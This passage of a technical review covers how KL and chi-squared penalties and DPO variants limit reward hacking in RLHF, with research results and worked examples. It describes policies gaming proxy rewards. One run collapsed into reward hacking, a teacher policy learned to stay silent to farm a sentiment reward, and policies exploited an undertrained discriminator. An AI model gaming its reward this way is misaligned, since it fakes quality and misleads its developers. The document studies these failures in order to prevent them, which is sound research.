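- In the language-model test, a 70-million-parameter reward model was the proxy, an 8-billion-parameter one stood in for the true reward, and the policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

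In the first four environments, actions affect which situations the policy reaches later, so the theorem applies to the policy's occupancy measure, which is how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. Because the researchers couldn't calculate this directly, they trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell the policy's behaviour from the reference's, and used its output to estimate the divergence between the two. They compared this method with the usual one, which penalises the difference between the two policies' choices in each situation.

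The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Environment | No penalty | Reference | Per-action KL | Per-action chi-squared | Occupancy KL | Occupancy chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
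| Diabetes | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Grid world | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | n/a | n/a |

Every penalty prevented the worst outcomes. Outside the language-model test, switching from per-action KL to per-action chi-squared made little difference, and the results were slightly worse in three of the four environments. Switching to occupancy measures improved the results in all four. Chi-squared was not always better than KL with occupancy measures either. In the pandemic simulator, KL scored −10.24 and chi-squared −10.68 when the researchers compared only the situations reached and ignored the actions.

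For the language model, the chi-squared penalty's advantage over KL was only 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. Its reliability is more persuasive, as it beat the reference at five of nine coefficients spanning a hundredfold range, while KL did so at two. With GPT-4o-mini as judge and the best coefficient for each penalty, the five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of comparisons with the SFT model. The KL runs won between 12% and 54%, because one collapsed into reward hacking.

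However, the comparison may be unfair to KL. The researchers put both penalties in the loss and used the k3 estimator for KL, which has the weakness that Tang and Munos identified. When a response has become 646 times as common, k3 pulls back with a strength just under 1, while the chi-squared term pulls back with a strength of about 646. A correctly implemented KL penalty might have avoided the collapse.

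The researchers also chose each coefficient by the true reward it produced, which developers cannot do in practice. They did not train a language model on the "true" reward because they found a policy could hack that too.

### Small changes over long tasks

A policy can stay close to the reference in every choice and still reach very different states. In the diabetes simulator, one policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference each time. Each dose was normal, but over many doses the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 14 strengths of per-action KL penalty in this simulator, and none produced a better result than the reference.

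As a simpler example, suppose an agent can take an irreversible action at any of 100 steps. The reference takes it with probability 0.1% at each step, and training raises this to 1%. Until the agent takes the action, the divergence is only 0.014 nats per step, but the chance of taking it at some point rises from 10% to 63%.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this problem affects a very wide class of penalties on the average per-action divergence, including KL and chi-squared. For any such penalty and any correlation $r$ below 1, there is a task in which some policy improves the penalised objective while its true reward falls below the reference's. Their proof uses a task so long that the average divergence becomes negligible. A penalty on the total divergence is harder to evade, because the total in the example above is about 0.9 nats, which a developer would notice.

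The distinction disappears for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, because the whole response counts as one action. For KL divergence, it also disappears when developers treat each token as an action and add up the per-token divergences, since only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The researchers expect the two measures to differ as developers train agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

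### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the exact worst case under the same assumption. For a given policy, they find the true reward that would be worst for it among all those with correlation $r$ to the proxy. They then train the policy to do as well as possible against that reward. In standard deviations, the worst-case gain is

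$$r\,\tilde g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \tilde g^2}$$

The subtraction under the second square root makes the guarantee stronger. Raising the proxy reward by $\tilde g$ uses up at least $\tilde g^2$ of the chi-squared divergence, so only the rest is available to exploit the proxy's errors. In the three-response example at β = 2, the subtraction raises the guaranteed gain in true reward from 0.024 to 0.030, which is exactly the actual gain. The match is exact because, with three responses, only two possible true rewards fit the assumptions, and the actual one is the worse of the two.

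The new method trains for the worst case, so it unsurprisingly had better worst-case results than the original in the same five environments. Its true rewards were similar. More usefully, Liu and colleagues found that the original implementation trained its discriminator too little to recognise some behaviour that the reference never showed, so policies could still exploit it. Training the discriminator for longer reduced such behaviour.

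Developers using either method must choose the value of $r$ themselves. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The value they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes.

### Errors with heavy tails

Another assumption is about how often the reward model makes extreme errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a score $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Extreme scores are then rare, but more likely than in a light-tailed distribution such as a bell curve, where the probability falls at least exponentially fast.

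If the reference's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, some policies can achieve arbitrarily large gains in average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference. One such policy raises the share of responses scoring above a very high threshold $t$ to $10/t$. Those responses add at least 10 points to the average. The KL divergence is roughly the new share multiplied by the logarithm of the factor by which the share increased. The table compares a heavy tail, where the reference's score exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, with a light one, where the probability is $e^{-t}$.

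| Score $t$ | New share of responses above $t$ | KL, light tail (nats) | KL, heavy tail (nats) | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

With the light tail, gaining the 10 points always requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats. With the heavy tail, the required divergence shrinks towards zero as the exploit becomes rarer and more extreme. Raising β does not help with the heavy tail, because the penalised objective can grow without limit at any fixed β. The formula for the optimal policy also cannot be used, because $Z$, the sum it divides by to make the probabilities total 1, is infinite.

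At a score of a million, 99.999% of the responses come from the same distribution as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average gain shrinks to zero along with the divergence. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The name may suggest more damage than the theorem implies, because the policy is almost identical to the reference. Unless the rare exploits are very harmful in themselves, the main problem is that training has achieved little.

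A possible remedy, which Kwa and colleagues did not test, is a chi-squared penalty. It would be extremely large for these exploits, as the last column of the table shows. By the same Cauchy-Schwarz argument as before, the rise in average proxy reward cannot exceed the proxy's standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This protection requires a finite standard deviation, which some heavy-tailed distributions do not have.

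The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed β would more probably increase both the reward and the divergence, which might also improve the true reward. They are more worried about holding the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. A higher-scoring exploit then raises the reward with little extra divergence, and the policy may give up quality elsewhere to offset that divergence.

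### When errors are light-tailed and independent

Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring result, similar to Gao and colleagues' result for ordinary noise. If the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero.

The formula for the optimum shows why. If $r$ is the true reward $V$ plus an error $X$, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ splits in two:

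$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{V+X}{\beta}\Big) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{V}{\beta}\Big)\exp\!\Big(\frac{X}{\beta}\Big)$$

When $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor does not change how the policy spreads its probability over values of $V$, so the policy gains as much true reward as it would from training directly on the true reward.

This is weak support for the anchor, because a smaller penalty always gives a better result under these assumptions. The penalty is harmless here, but the true reward is protected because the errors are independent.

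Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores. They gave 30,000 sequences of random tokens to two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and one called Starling 7B-alpha. They also had Starling score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The Pythia-based model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly like bell curves, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

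Random samples reveal little about the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed for attacking language models. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its probability under Llama was about $e^{-1340}$. Using it in 1% of responses would add about 13.35 nats of KL divergence from Llama and raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points.

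These tests suggest that heavy tails were not a problem for the two models, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. But light tails alone do not make a reward model safe. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall in their experiments, which the reassuring theorem rules out when its assumptions hold. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption is the one that fails. Response C illustrates this failure because it is the only response with an error and also the worst of the three, so error and quality are not independent.

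The weaker assumption that the proxy is right on average at every level of quality is also insufficient. Suppose its errors are large for mediocre responses and zero for very good or very bad ones. An extremely high score then almost always comes from a mediocre response with a large positive error, because excellent responses are much rarer. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore eventually stops improving the true reward.

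### Bounded rewards

Developers can rule out heavy tails by limiting the reward to a fixed range. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the optimal policy cannot make any response, or any group of responses, more than $\exp(1/\beta)$ times as common as under the reference. With β at 0.05, this factor is about 485 million. A string of gibberish with probability $e^{-100}$ under the reference cannot exceed $e^{-80}$, whatever score the reward model gives it. But the bound does not limit a habit that the reference already shows in 10% of its answers.

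Limiting the reward can also make it less accurate. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where a few huge gains and losses matter most. If its rewards were capped, the agent would have no reason to consider exactly how large those gains and losses were.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma2-2B with different limits on the reward. DeepSeek-V3, a larger language model, judged the trained models' answers against the SFT model's. Lowering a ceiling on the reward reduced reward hacking. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced it, increasing the win rate while lowering the proxy reward.

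Their preferred method, Preference As Reward, subtracts the reference answer's score from the score of the policy's answer, then uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the difference into a probability, which becomes the reward. If A is the reference answer in the three-response example, A now earns 0.50, B earns 0.73 and C earns 0.98. C still has the highest reward, but its lead over A is now about twice B's lead, down from four times. With the best choice of β under a KL penalty, the true reward rises from 1.125 to about 1.28.

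In Fu and colleagues' main comparison, the new method had the highest win rate at the end of training. With ordinary PPO and five of the alternatives, the proxy reward rose while the win rate fell. One of those five clipped each reward to within one standard deviation of the running average, so the upper limit on rewards could rise along with the scores. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, the new method won by at least 5 percentage points.

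These results support bounded rewards, but for a different reason from the one in Kwa and colleagues' theorem. Fu and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to more stable training. PPO relies on a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make that prediction harder. Fu and colleagues also say that reward hacking is unavoidable if training continues long enough, and that their method gives developers more time to stop.

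### Closeness to an imitator

A guarantee that rare responses stay rare is useful only if harmful behaviour is already rare under the reference. The reference is usually a model trained to imitate people, and it may give some probability to things those people would never do.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule by which two towns that are each within a mile of a third must be within two miles of each other. Suppose that trusted people never take some action, and a model that imitates them takes it 1% of the time. The divergence from the people to the model is only 0.01 nats, and a policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it. Yet the divergence from the policy to the people is infinite, because the policy sometimes takes an action that they never take.

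Imitation training doesn't prevent this, because it penalises a model strongly for giving too little probability to what people did, but only slightly for giving some probability to what they never did.

### Unfamiliar situations

Cohen and colleagues prove that this gap can be serious for an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. The imitator assigns an initial weight to every computable account of how people behave, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. It then updates these weights based on what it observes.

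Suppose something happens that the imitator has never seen before. One account of human behaviour is that people act as usual until this event, and then do whatever maximises the proxy reward. This account seems absurd, but it fits all past behaviour as well as the sensible account does. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the absurd account therefore keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the sensible one's weight. A policy can then behave this way with a KL divergence from the imitator of roughly 0.69Δ nats, which is about 14 nats if Δ is 20.

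How far the policy must diverge from the reference depends on how simply the event, the reward and the calculation of a good policy can be described, not on how safe the people were or how long the policy keeps maximising reward. More data helps only by making simple new events harder to find, and the researchers prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

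The chi-squared penalty for the switch would be much larger, up to about $2^{\Delta}$, or a million when Δ is 20. But it would still measure distance from the imitator rather than from the people it imitates.

No real system can run Solomonoff induction, and language models may not assign probability to such strange accounts in the same way. The theorem also concerns the total divergence over an agent's lifetime, whereas RLHF usually penalises each response separately. The result is alarming only if nearly maximal proxy reward requires harmful behaviour, which Cohen and colleagues argue is plausible for very capable agents.

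### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether part of the argument applies to real models. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open pretrained model, as both the reference and the starting point for a simulated conversation. The policy played a teacher, and Mixtral played the student. After each of the student's replies, a sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

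The researchers designed the policy so that its total KL divergence could not exceed a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. They did this because an ordinary penalty did not restrain the policy once it found a high-reward strategy, and a stronger penalty stopped it from learning at all. They trained four policies with the smaller budget and three with the larger, and discarded one of the four that had learned much less than the others.

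The policies learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silence left room for many more turns. The first few silences used a large part of the budget. After that, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so staying silent used very little more. The policy with a 20-nat budget also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more turns.

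Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, a budget of 10 nats lets a policy adopt a pattern that the reference would produce once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy stayed within 10 nats of the reference but was more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the reference had learned to imitate.

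GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained model's conversations to those of the 10-nat policy in 84.7% of comparisons, and to those of the 20-nat policy in 88.7%. Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower divergence per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. Behaviour can therefore change a lot even when the divergence per token is low, as in the example of the irreversible action.

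The experiment confirms that a policy can steer an imitator into a simple, unhuman pattern with little divergence from the reference. The theorem also requires reward maximisation itself to be simple, which the experiment doesn't show, because silence is simple whether or not it maximises reward. The reference was also a raw pretrained model. If it had been an SFT model trained on good teaching conversations, silence might have required much more divergence.

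### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues prove that replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, would be worse. The best policy under a total variation limit raises the probability only of actions that maximise the proxy reward, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

They propose changing the reference instead. Their imitator keeps every model of human behaviour that remains plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. Suppose one model gives action A a probability of 70%, action B 29% and a harmful action 1%, while another gives them 60%, 40% and 0%. The imitator then gives them 60%, 29% and 0%. The remaining 11% is the probability that it asks a person for help.

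If the correct account of how the people act is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people would. Any policy's divergence from the people is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so a limit on divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the people. The imitator can provably keep the correct account with any desired probability short of certainty if it treats enough accounts as plausible.

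More inclusive settings also produce more disagreement between accounts, and so more requests for help. These requests become rarer over time, though, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite over an infinite future. A policy close to such a reference might also be unable to do much that people would not do, including things they would welcome.

Nobody has yet found a practical way to build this imitator, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it. An ensemble of models could stand in for the set of plausible accounts, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important possibility.

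## What does the reference model do in direct preference optimisation?

In RLHF, the training program measures drift on responses the policy has just generated. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses a frozen reference model, but developers train the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs, so it generates no responses during training. DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO-based RLHF, and did at least as well at summarising and single-turn dialogue.

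*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the usual account, in which the reference model implicitly builds the KL constraint into the loss. This is accurate when the preference data cover every response the policy might give, but real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of them.

### From the optimal policy to a loss

The derivation starts from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, $\pi^* = \pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)/Z$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

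$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is very expensive even to estimate, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference in rewards that the Bradley-Terry formula uses. If $y_w$ is the preferred response in a pair and $y_l$ the rejected one, the predicted probability that labellers prefer $y_w$ is $\sigma(\beta h)$, where

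$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

DPO then trains the policy in the way that developers train a reward model, by minimising the average of

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h)$$

Rafailov and colleagues call $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ the implicit reward, because the policy and the reference together act as a reward model.

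The reference contributes only one fixed number to each pair, $\log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big)$. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so for every pair $h$ starts at zero and the loss starts at ln 2, about 0.69.

Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight proportional to $\sigma(-\beta h)$, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy learns the pair. It falls to 0.12 when $\beta h$ reaches 2, which requires an $h$ of 2 if β is 1 and an $h$ of 20 if β is 0.1. When $h$ is 20, the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of about 485 million. A small β therefore lets training raise these odds much further before the updates fade. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

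### What one pair leaves open

In the earlier three-response example, the true rewards of A, B and C were 1, 2 and −3. Suppose β is 1 and the preference data contain one pair, in which labellers preferred B to A. The table compares two policies that have learned this pair equally well.

| Policy | A | B | C | Log-ratio for B | Log-ratio for A | $h$ | DPO loss | KL (nats) | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
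| Reference | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.10 |
| B gains | 55.1% | 44.8% | 0.1% | 1.51 | −0.49 | 2.00 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 1.44 |
| C gains | 5.5% | 4.5% | 90.0% | −0.79 | −2.79 | 2.00 | 0.13 | 5.93 | −2.56 |

When C gains probability, the preferred response B becomes less than half as likely as it was. The loss still falls to 0.13, because A's probability falls by an even larger factor. The loss depends only on the difference between A's and B's log-ratios, and C does not appear in it.

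RLHF with the same β would clearly distinguish these policies. The reward model in the earlier example gave C a score of 5, so the policy that mostly produces C would get a proxy reward of 4.64. Subtracting its penalty of 5.93 would leave −1.29, compared with 1.10 for the reference.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that DPO keeps the ratio of two responses' probabilities fairly close to the reference model's ratio, but does not keep either probability close to its original value.

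The policy that mostly produces C is still the exact optimum of a KL-penalised objective. Its implicit rewards are −2.79 for A, −0.79 for B and 6.80 for C, and maximising them under the KL penalty with β at 1 gives the same policy. Any policy that gives every response some probability is optimal in this sense, because its log-ratios to the reference define a suitable reward. DPO can therefore solve a KL-constrained problem and still produce a policy far from the reference. If the implicit reward for an unseen response is wrong, the policy's probability for that response is wrong too.

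### Why preferred responses often become less likely

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, explain why the preferred responses often lose probability during DPO. Developers usually train the reference on the preferred responses first, so those responses are roughly typical of what it produces. Over the reference's own responses, the average log-ratio is

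$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

A divergence is never negative, so this average can only fall as the policy moves away from the reference. In their experiments, summaries got better at first as the preferred responses became less likely, then got worse. Some loss of probability is therefore normal and seems necessary for improvement.

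The lost probability moves to other responses, which may be better. If the dataset contains only mediocre answers, a network that has learned what makes one of them better than another may generalise to good answers outside the dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that lowering the probability of both responses in a pair is then right. It also shows that without such generalisation, DPO can make poor responses more likely.

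Rafailov and colleagues tested how easily probability moves to unseen responses, using a small recurrent network that chose one of three actions at each of several steps. The data contained a single preference between two sequences of actions. They first trained the network to imitate the preferred sequence, then applied DPO or one of two related losses. All three losses made both sequences less likely and gave substantial probability to some sequences that were not in the data.

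Conflicting labels constrain the policy even less. If one labeller prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, the loss is lowest when the ratio of A's probability to B's is the same as in the reference model. The loss is the same whether A and B together have all the probability or almost none of it.

### Preferences that look certain

A different problem affects responses that are in the data. If labellers prefer B to A 80% of the time, the average loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta h)$ equals 0.8, so $h$ has a finite target of $1.39/\beta$. If every label favours B, the loss keeps falling as $h$ increases, so $h$ has no finite target.

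*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that in this case the optimal policy never produces the rejected response, whatever the value of β. A larger β makes the updates shrink sooner, but the policy still approaches the same limit.

Labels can look unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer B and three people chosen at random label the pair, all three choose B 51% of the time. If a dataset has only one label for each pair, every preference in it looks certain.

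In principle, RLHF has the same weakness, because a reward model that fits unanimous labels perfectly would need infinite rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids it in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. The KL penalty can then restrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, although developers can still stop training early.

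Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the DPO loss with a squared error:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

This gives $h$ a finite target even when the labels are unanimous, and overshooting the target increases the loss. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and the labels always prefer the same one. The optimal IPO policy produces the preferred response 99.3% of the time when β is 0.1, 62% when β is 1 and 51% when β is 10. The optimal DPO policy produces it 100% of the time in each case.

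The researchers tested the DPO and IPO losses on problems with three possible responses and no language model, training for 18,000 steps and repeating each run ten times. When one response beat both others, DPO raised its probability to 1 at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference when β was large.

IPO does not solve the problem of unseen responses. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that its optimum is unique only if the data cover every response the policy can produce. In the three-response example, IPO's target at β = 0.25 is 2, so the policy that mostly produces C and the policy that favours B both minimise the IPO loss.

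### Why offline data cannot measure the policy's drift

DPO does not sample responses from the policy during training, so the training program cannot estimate the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The preference pairs come from another model or an earlier stage of training. The program can use them to compute the probability the policy assigns to those responses, but not to measure how often the policy now produces other responses.

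Song and colleagues formalise this difference in a theorem about coverage, which is how well the data represent the responses a policy will produce. Their global coverage condition sets a fixed limit on the ratio between a response's probability under any policy that training could produce and its probability under the reference. Their local condition applies this limit only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

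They prove that DPO needs global coverage to be sure of finding a near-optimal policy, while RLHF needs only local coverage, because its penalty keeps the policy within the region where local coverage applies. Without global coverage, a policy trained offline can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference. For standard language models, the divergence would be finite but could still be very large.

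The local condition can be a strong one. A policy within 6 nats of the reference can produce some response half the time, even if that makes the response more than 160,000 times as common as it was under the reference. The reward model may have seen no examples of such a response. Song and colleagues' theorem shows that RLHF has a real advantage over DPO, but its guarantee is weak if responses can become that much more common.

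The researchers also built a hybrid method, HyPO, which trains on the fixed pairs with the DPO loss and also penalises the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, measured on responses the policy generates. This requires no new labels. On the Reddit summarisation task, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO, with GPT-4 as judge, and stayed closer to the reference. It also scored higher on general chat benchmarks. Both methods use a reference model and a DPO loss, so HyPO's advantage comes from measuring drift on the policy's own responses.

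### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO has no explicit proxy reward to exploit, so it was unclear whether quality would rise and then fall as it does in RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested this on the Reddit summarisation data with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose hinge loss stops pushing a pair apart once $\beta h$ reaches 1. They tried seven values of β for each loss and model size, for a total of 63 configurations. GPT-4 judged each model's summaries against those in the dataset at four points during training and after one full pass through the data.

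For all three losses, the win rate rose and then declined as β fell and the policy moved further from the reference. Configurations with a weak constraint often reached their best win rate after only 25% of the data. The model had not yet seen any example twice, so repeated exposure to the same pairs cannot explain the decline.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, in which quality depends on the square root of the KL divergence, also fitted these curves. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about equally well, so the result supports the general shape more than that particular formula.

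Model size mattered more than policy size had in Gao and colleagues' experiments. With the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference and began to overoptimise almost immediately. In DPO, the policy also acts as the reward model, so a small policy means a small reward model, which may explain the difference.

IPO generally stayed closer to the reference than DPO did, and declined less. With the largest model, it showed little or no overoptimisation. The finite target therefore seems to help with real language models as well as with the three-response problems, although smaller models still declined.

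Developers could not have detected the decline from the usual training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking the pairs had almost no correlation with the quality of the summaries. For IPO, the correlation disappeared once the researchers compared models of the same size. The loss was no more informative. Developers therefore have to judge actual responses to know when to stop training, as they do in RLHF.

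When the researchers also penalised longer responses in training the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the curve changed but quality still rose and then fell. Implicit rewards depended more heavily on length in smaller models and in models held closer to the reference. The researchers suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference, learns the simplest feature that distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones. If so, a larger β could make padding a bigger part of what the policy learns, even as it limits the total change.

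### A stricter penalty in one line

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence is the wrong measure of distance when the data come from the reference. They measure a policy's coverage with the coefficient

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

which is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. If a reward model's typical error on the reference's responses is $\epsilon$ (the square root of its mean squared error), then its average error on the policy's responses is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}$. In the three-response example, the policy that favours B has a coefficient of 2.4, so its average error is at most 1.5 times $\epsilon$. For the policy that mostly produces C, the coefficient is 810 and the error could be 28 times $\epsilon$. A chi-squared penalty grows with this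 potential error, whereas the KL divergence between the policy and the reference is only 5.93 nats.

Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), changes one line of DPO. For each response, let $z$ be the policy's probability divided by the reference's. DPO uses $\log z$ in its loss, and χPO uses

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

The extra $z$ corresponds to a chi-squared penalty. The logarithm is still needed because the optimum under a chi-squared penalty alone can give some responses zero probability, in which case the rearrangement behind DPO fails. The method also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards in each pair.

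For the policy that mostly produces C, this change raises C's implicit reward from 6.8 to about 907, with β at 1.

Huang and colleagues show the consequences with four responses, which are renamed here for clarity. "Safe" is common and moderately good, and "Dull" is common and worthless. "Good" and "Bad" are each so rare that 100 comparisons contain neither of them about 13% of the time. The learner considers two possible reward functions, which differ only in whether Good or Bad is the better of the two. The data cannot distinguish them, so suppose the learner chooses the wrong one. With β at 0.1, the formulas for the two methods give these policies:

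| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 40.2% | 93.4% |
| Good | 1 | 0 | 0.5% | 0.003% | 0.04% |
| Bad | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 59.6% | 2.9% |
| Dull | 0 | 0 | 49% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Expected true reward | | | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

Both methods use the same faulty rewards. DPO makes Bad the most common response and makes both responses in the data less likely. χPO mostly produces Safe, which the data support. Doubling β to 0.2 would correct much of this in this case, raising DPO's share of Safe to 83%. However, Huang and colleagues prove, with a more elaborate example, that on some problems no β makes DPO competitive.

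Their main theorem compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi'$. If $T$ is a policy's expected true reward and the data contain $n$ comparisons, then for a suitable β and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$T(\pi') - T(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi') \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible true reward, $V$ is a limit on differences in implicit reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from, and $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. The only policy whose coverage appears on the right-hand side is $\pi'$. With enough data, χPO therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Known guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy that training could choose.

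This shows how the amount of data developers need grows as coverage gets worse, but it is a poor estimate of how many comparisons they need. If true rewards can reach 5, the factor $e^{2R}$ alone is about 22,000. The best β also depends on quantities that developers do not know.

The theorem assumes that implicit rewards stay within the limit $V$ for every response, including those outside the dataset. This rules out the policy that mostly produces C unless $V$ is very large. The clipping in χPO's loss applies only to the pairs in the data, so it does not enforce the assumption for unseen responses. The theorem also requires preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a guarantee of this kind if preferences can be circular, so that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

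They also prove that a popular alternative, adding an imitation term to the DPO loss to keep the probability of the reference model's responses from falling, does not give the same protection in general.

### The summarisation results

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as judge. The table shows win rates averaged over three runs, with standard errors.

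| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

At DPO's standard setting of one pass with β = 0.05, DPO and χPO performed equally well within the margin of error. DPO deteriorated with more training and collapsed with a smaller β. χPO was much more stable, though it still lost about 8 points between the second and fourth passes at β = 0.05.

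Comparing the methods at the same β favours χPO, because its loss contains an additional penalty that holds the policy closer to the reference. It is fairer to compare each method at its best setting, where the difference was only 0.7 points. The experiment is better evidence that χPO tolerates badly chosen settings than that it produces better models.

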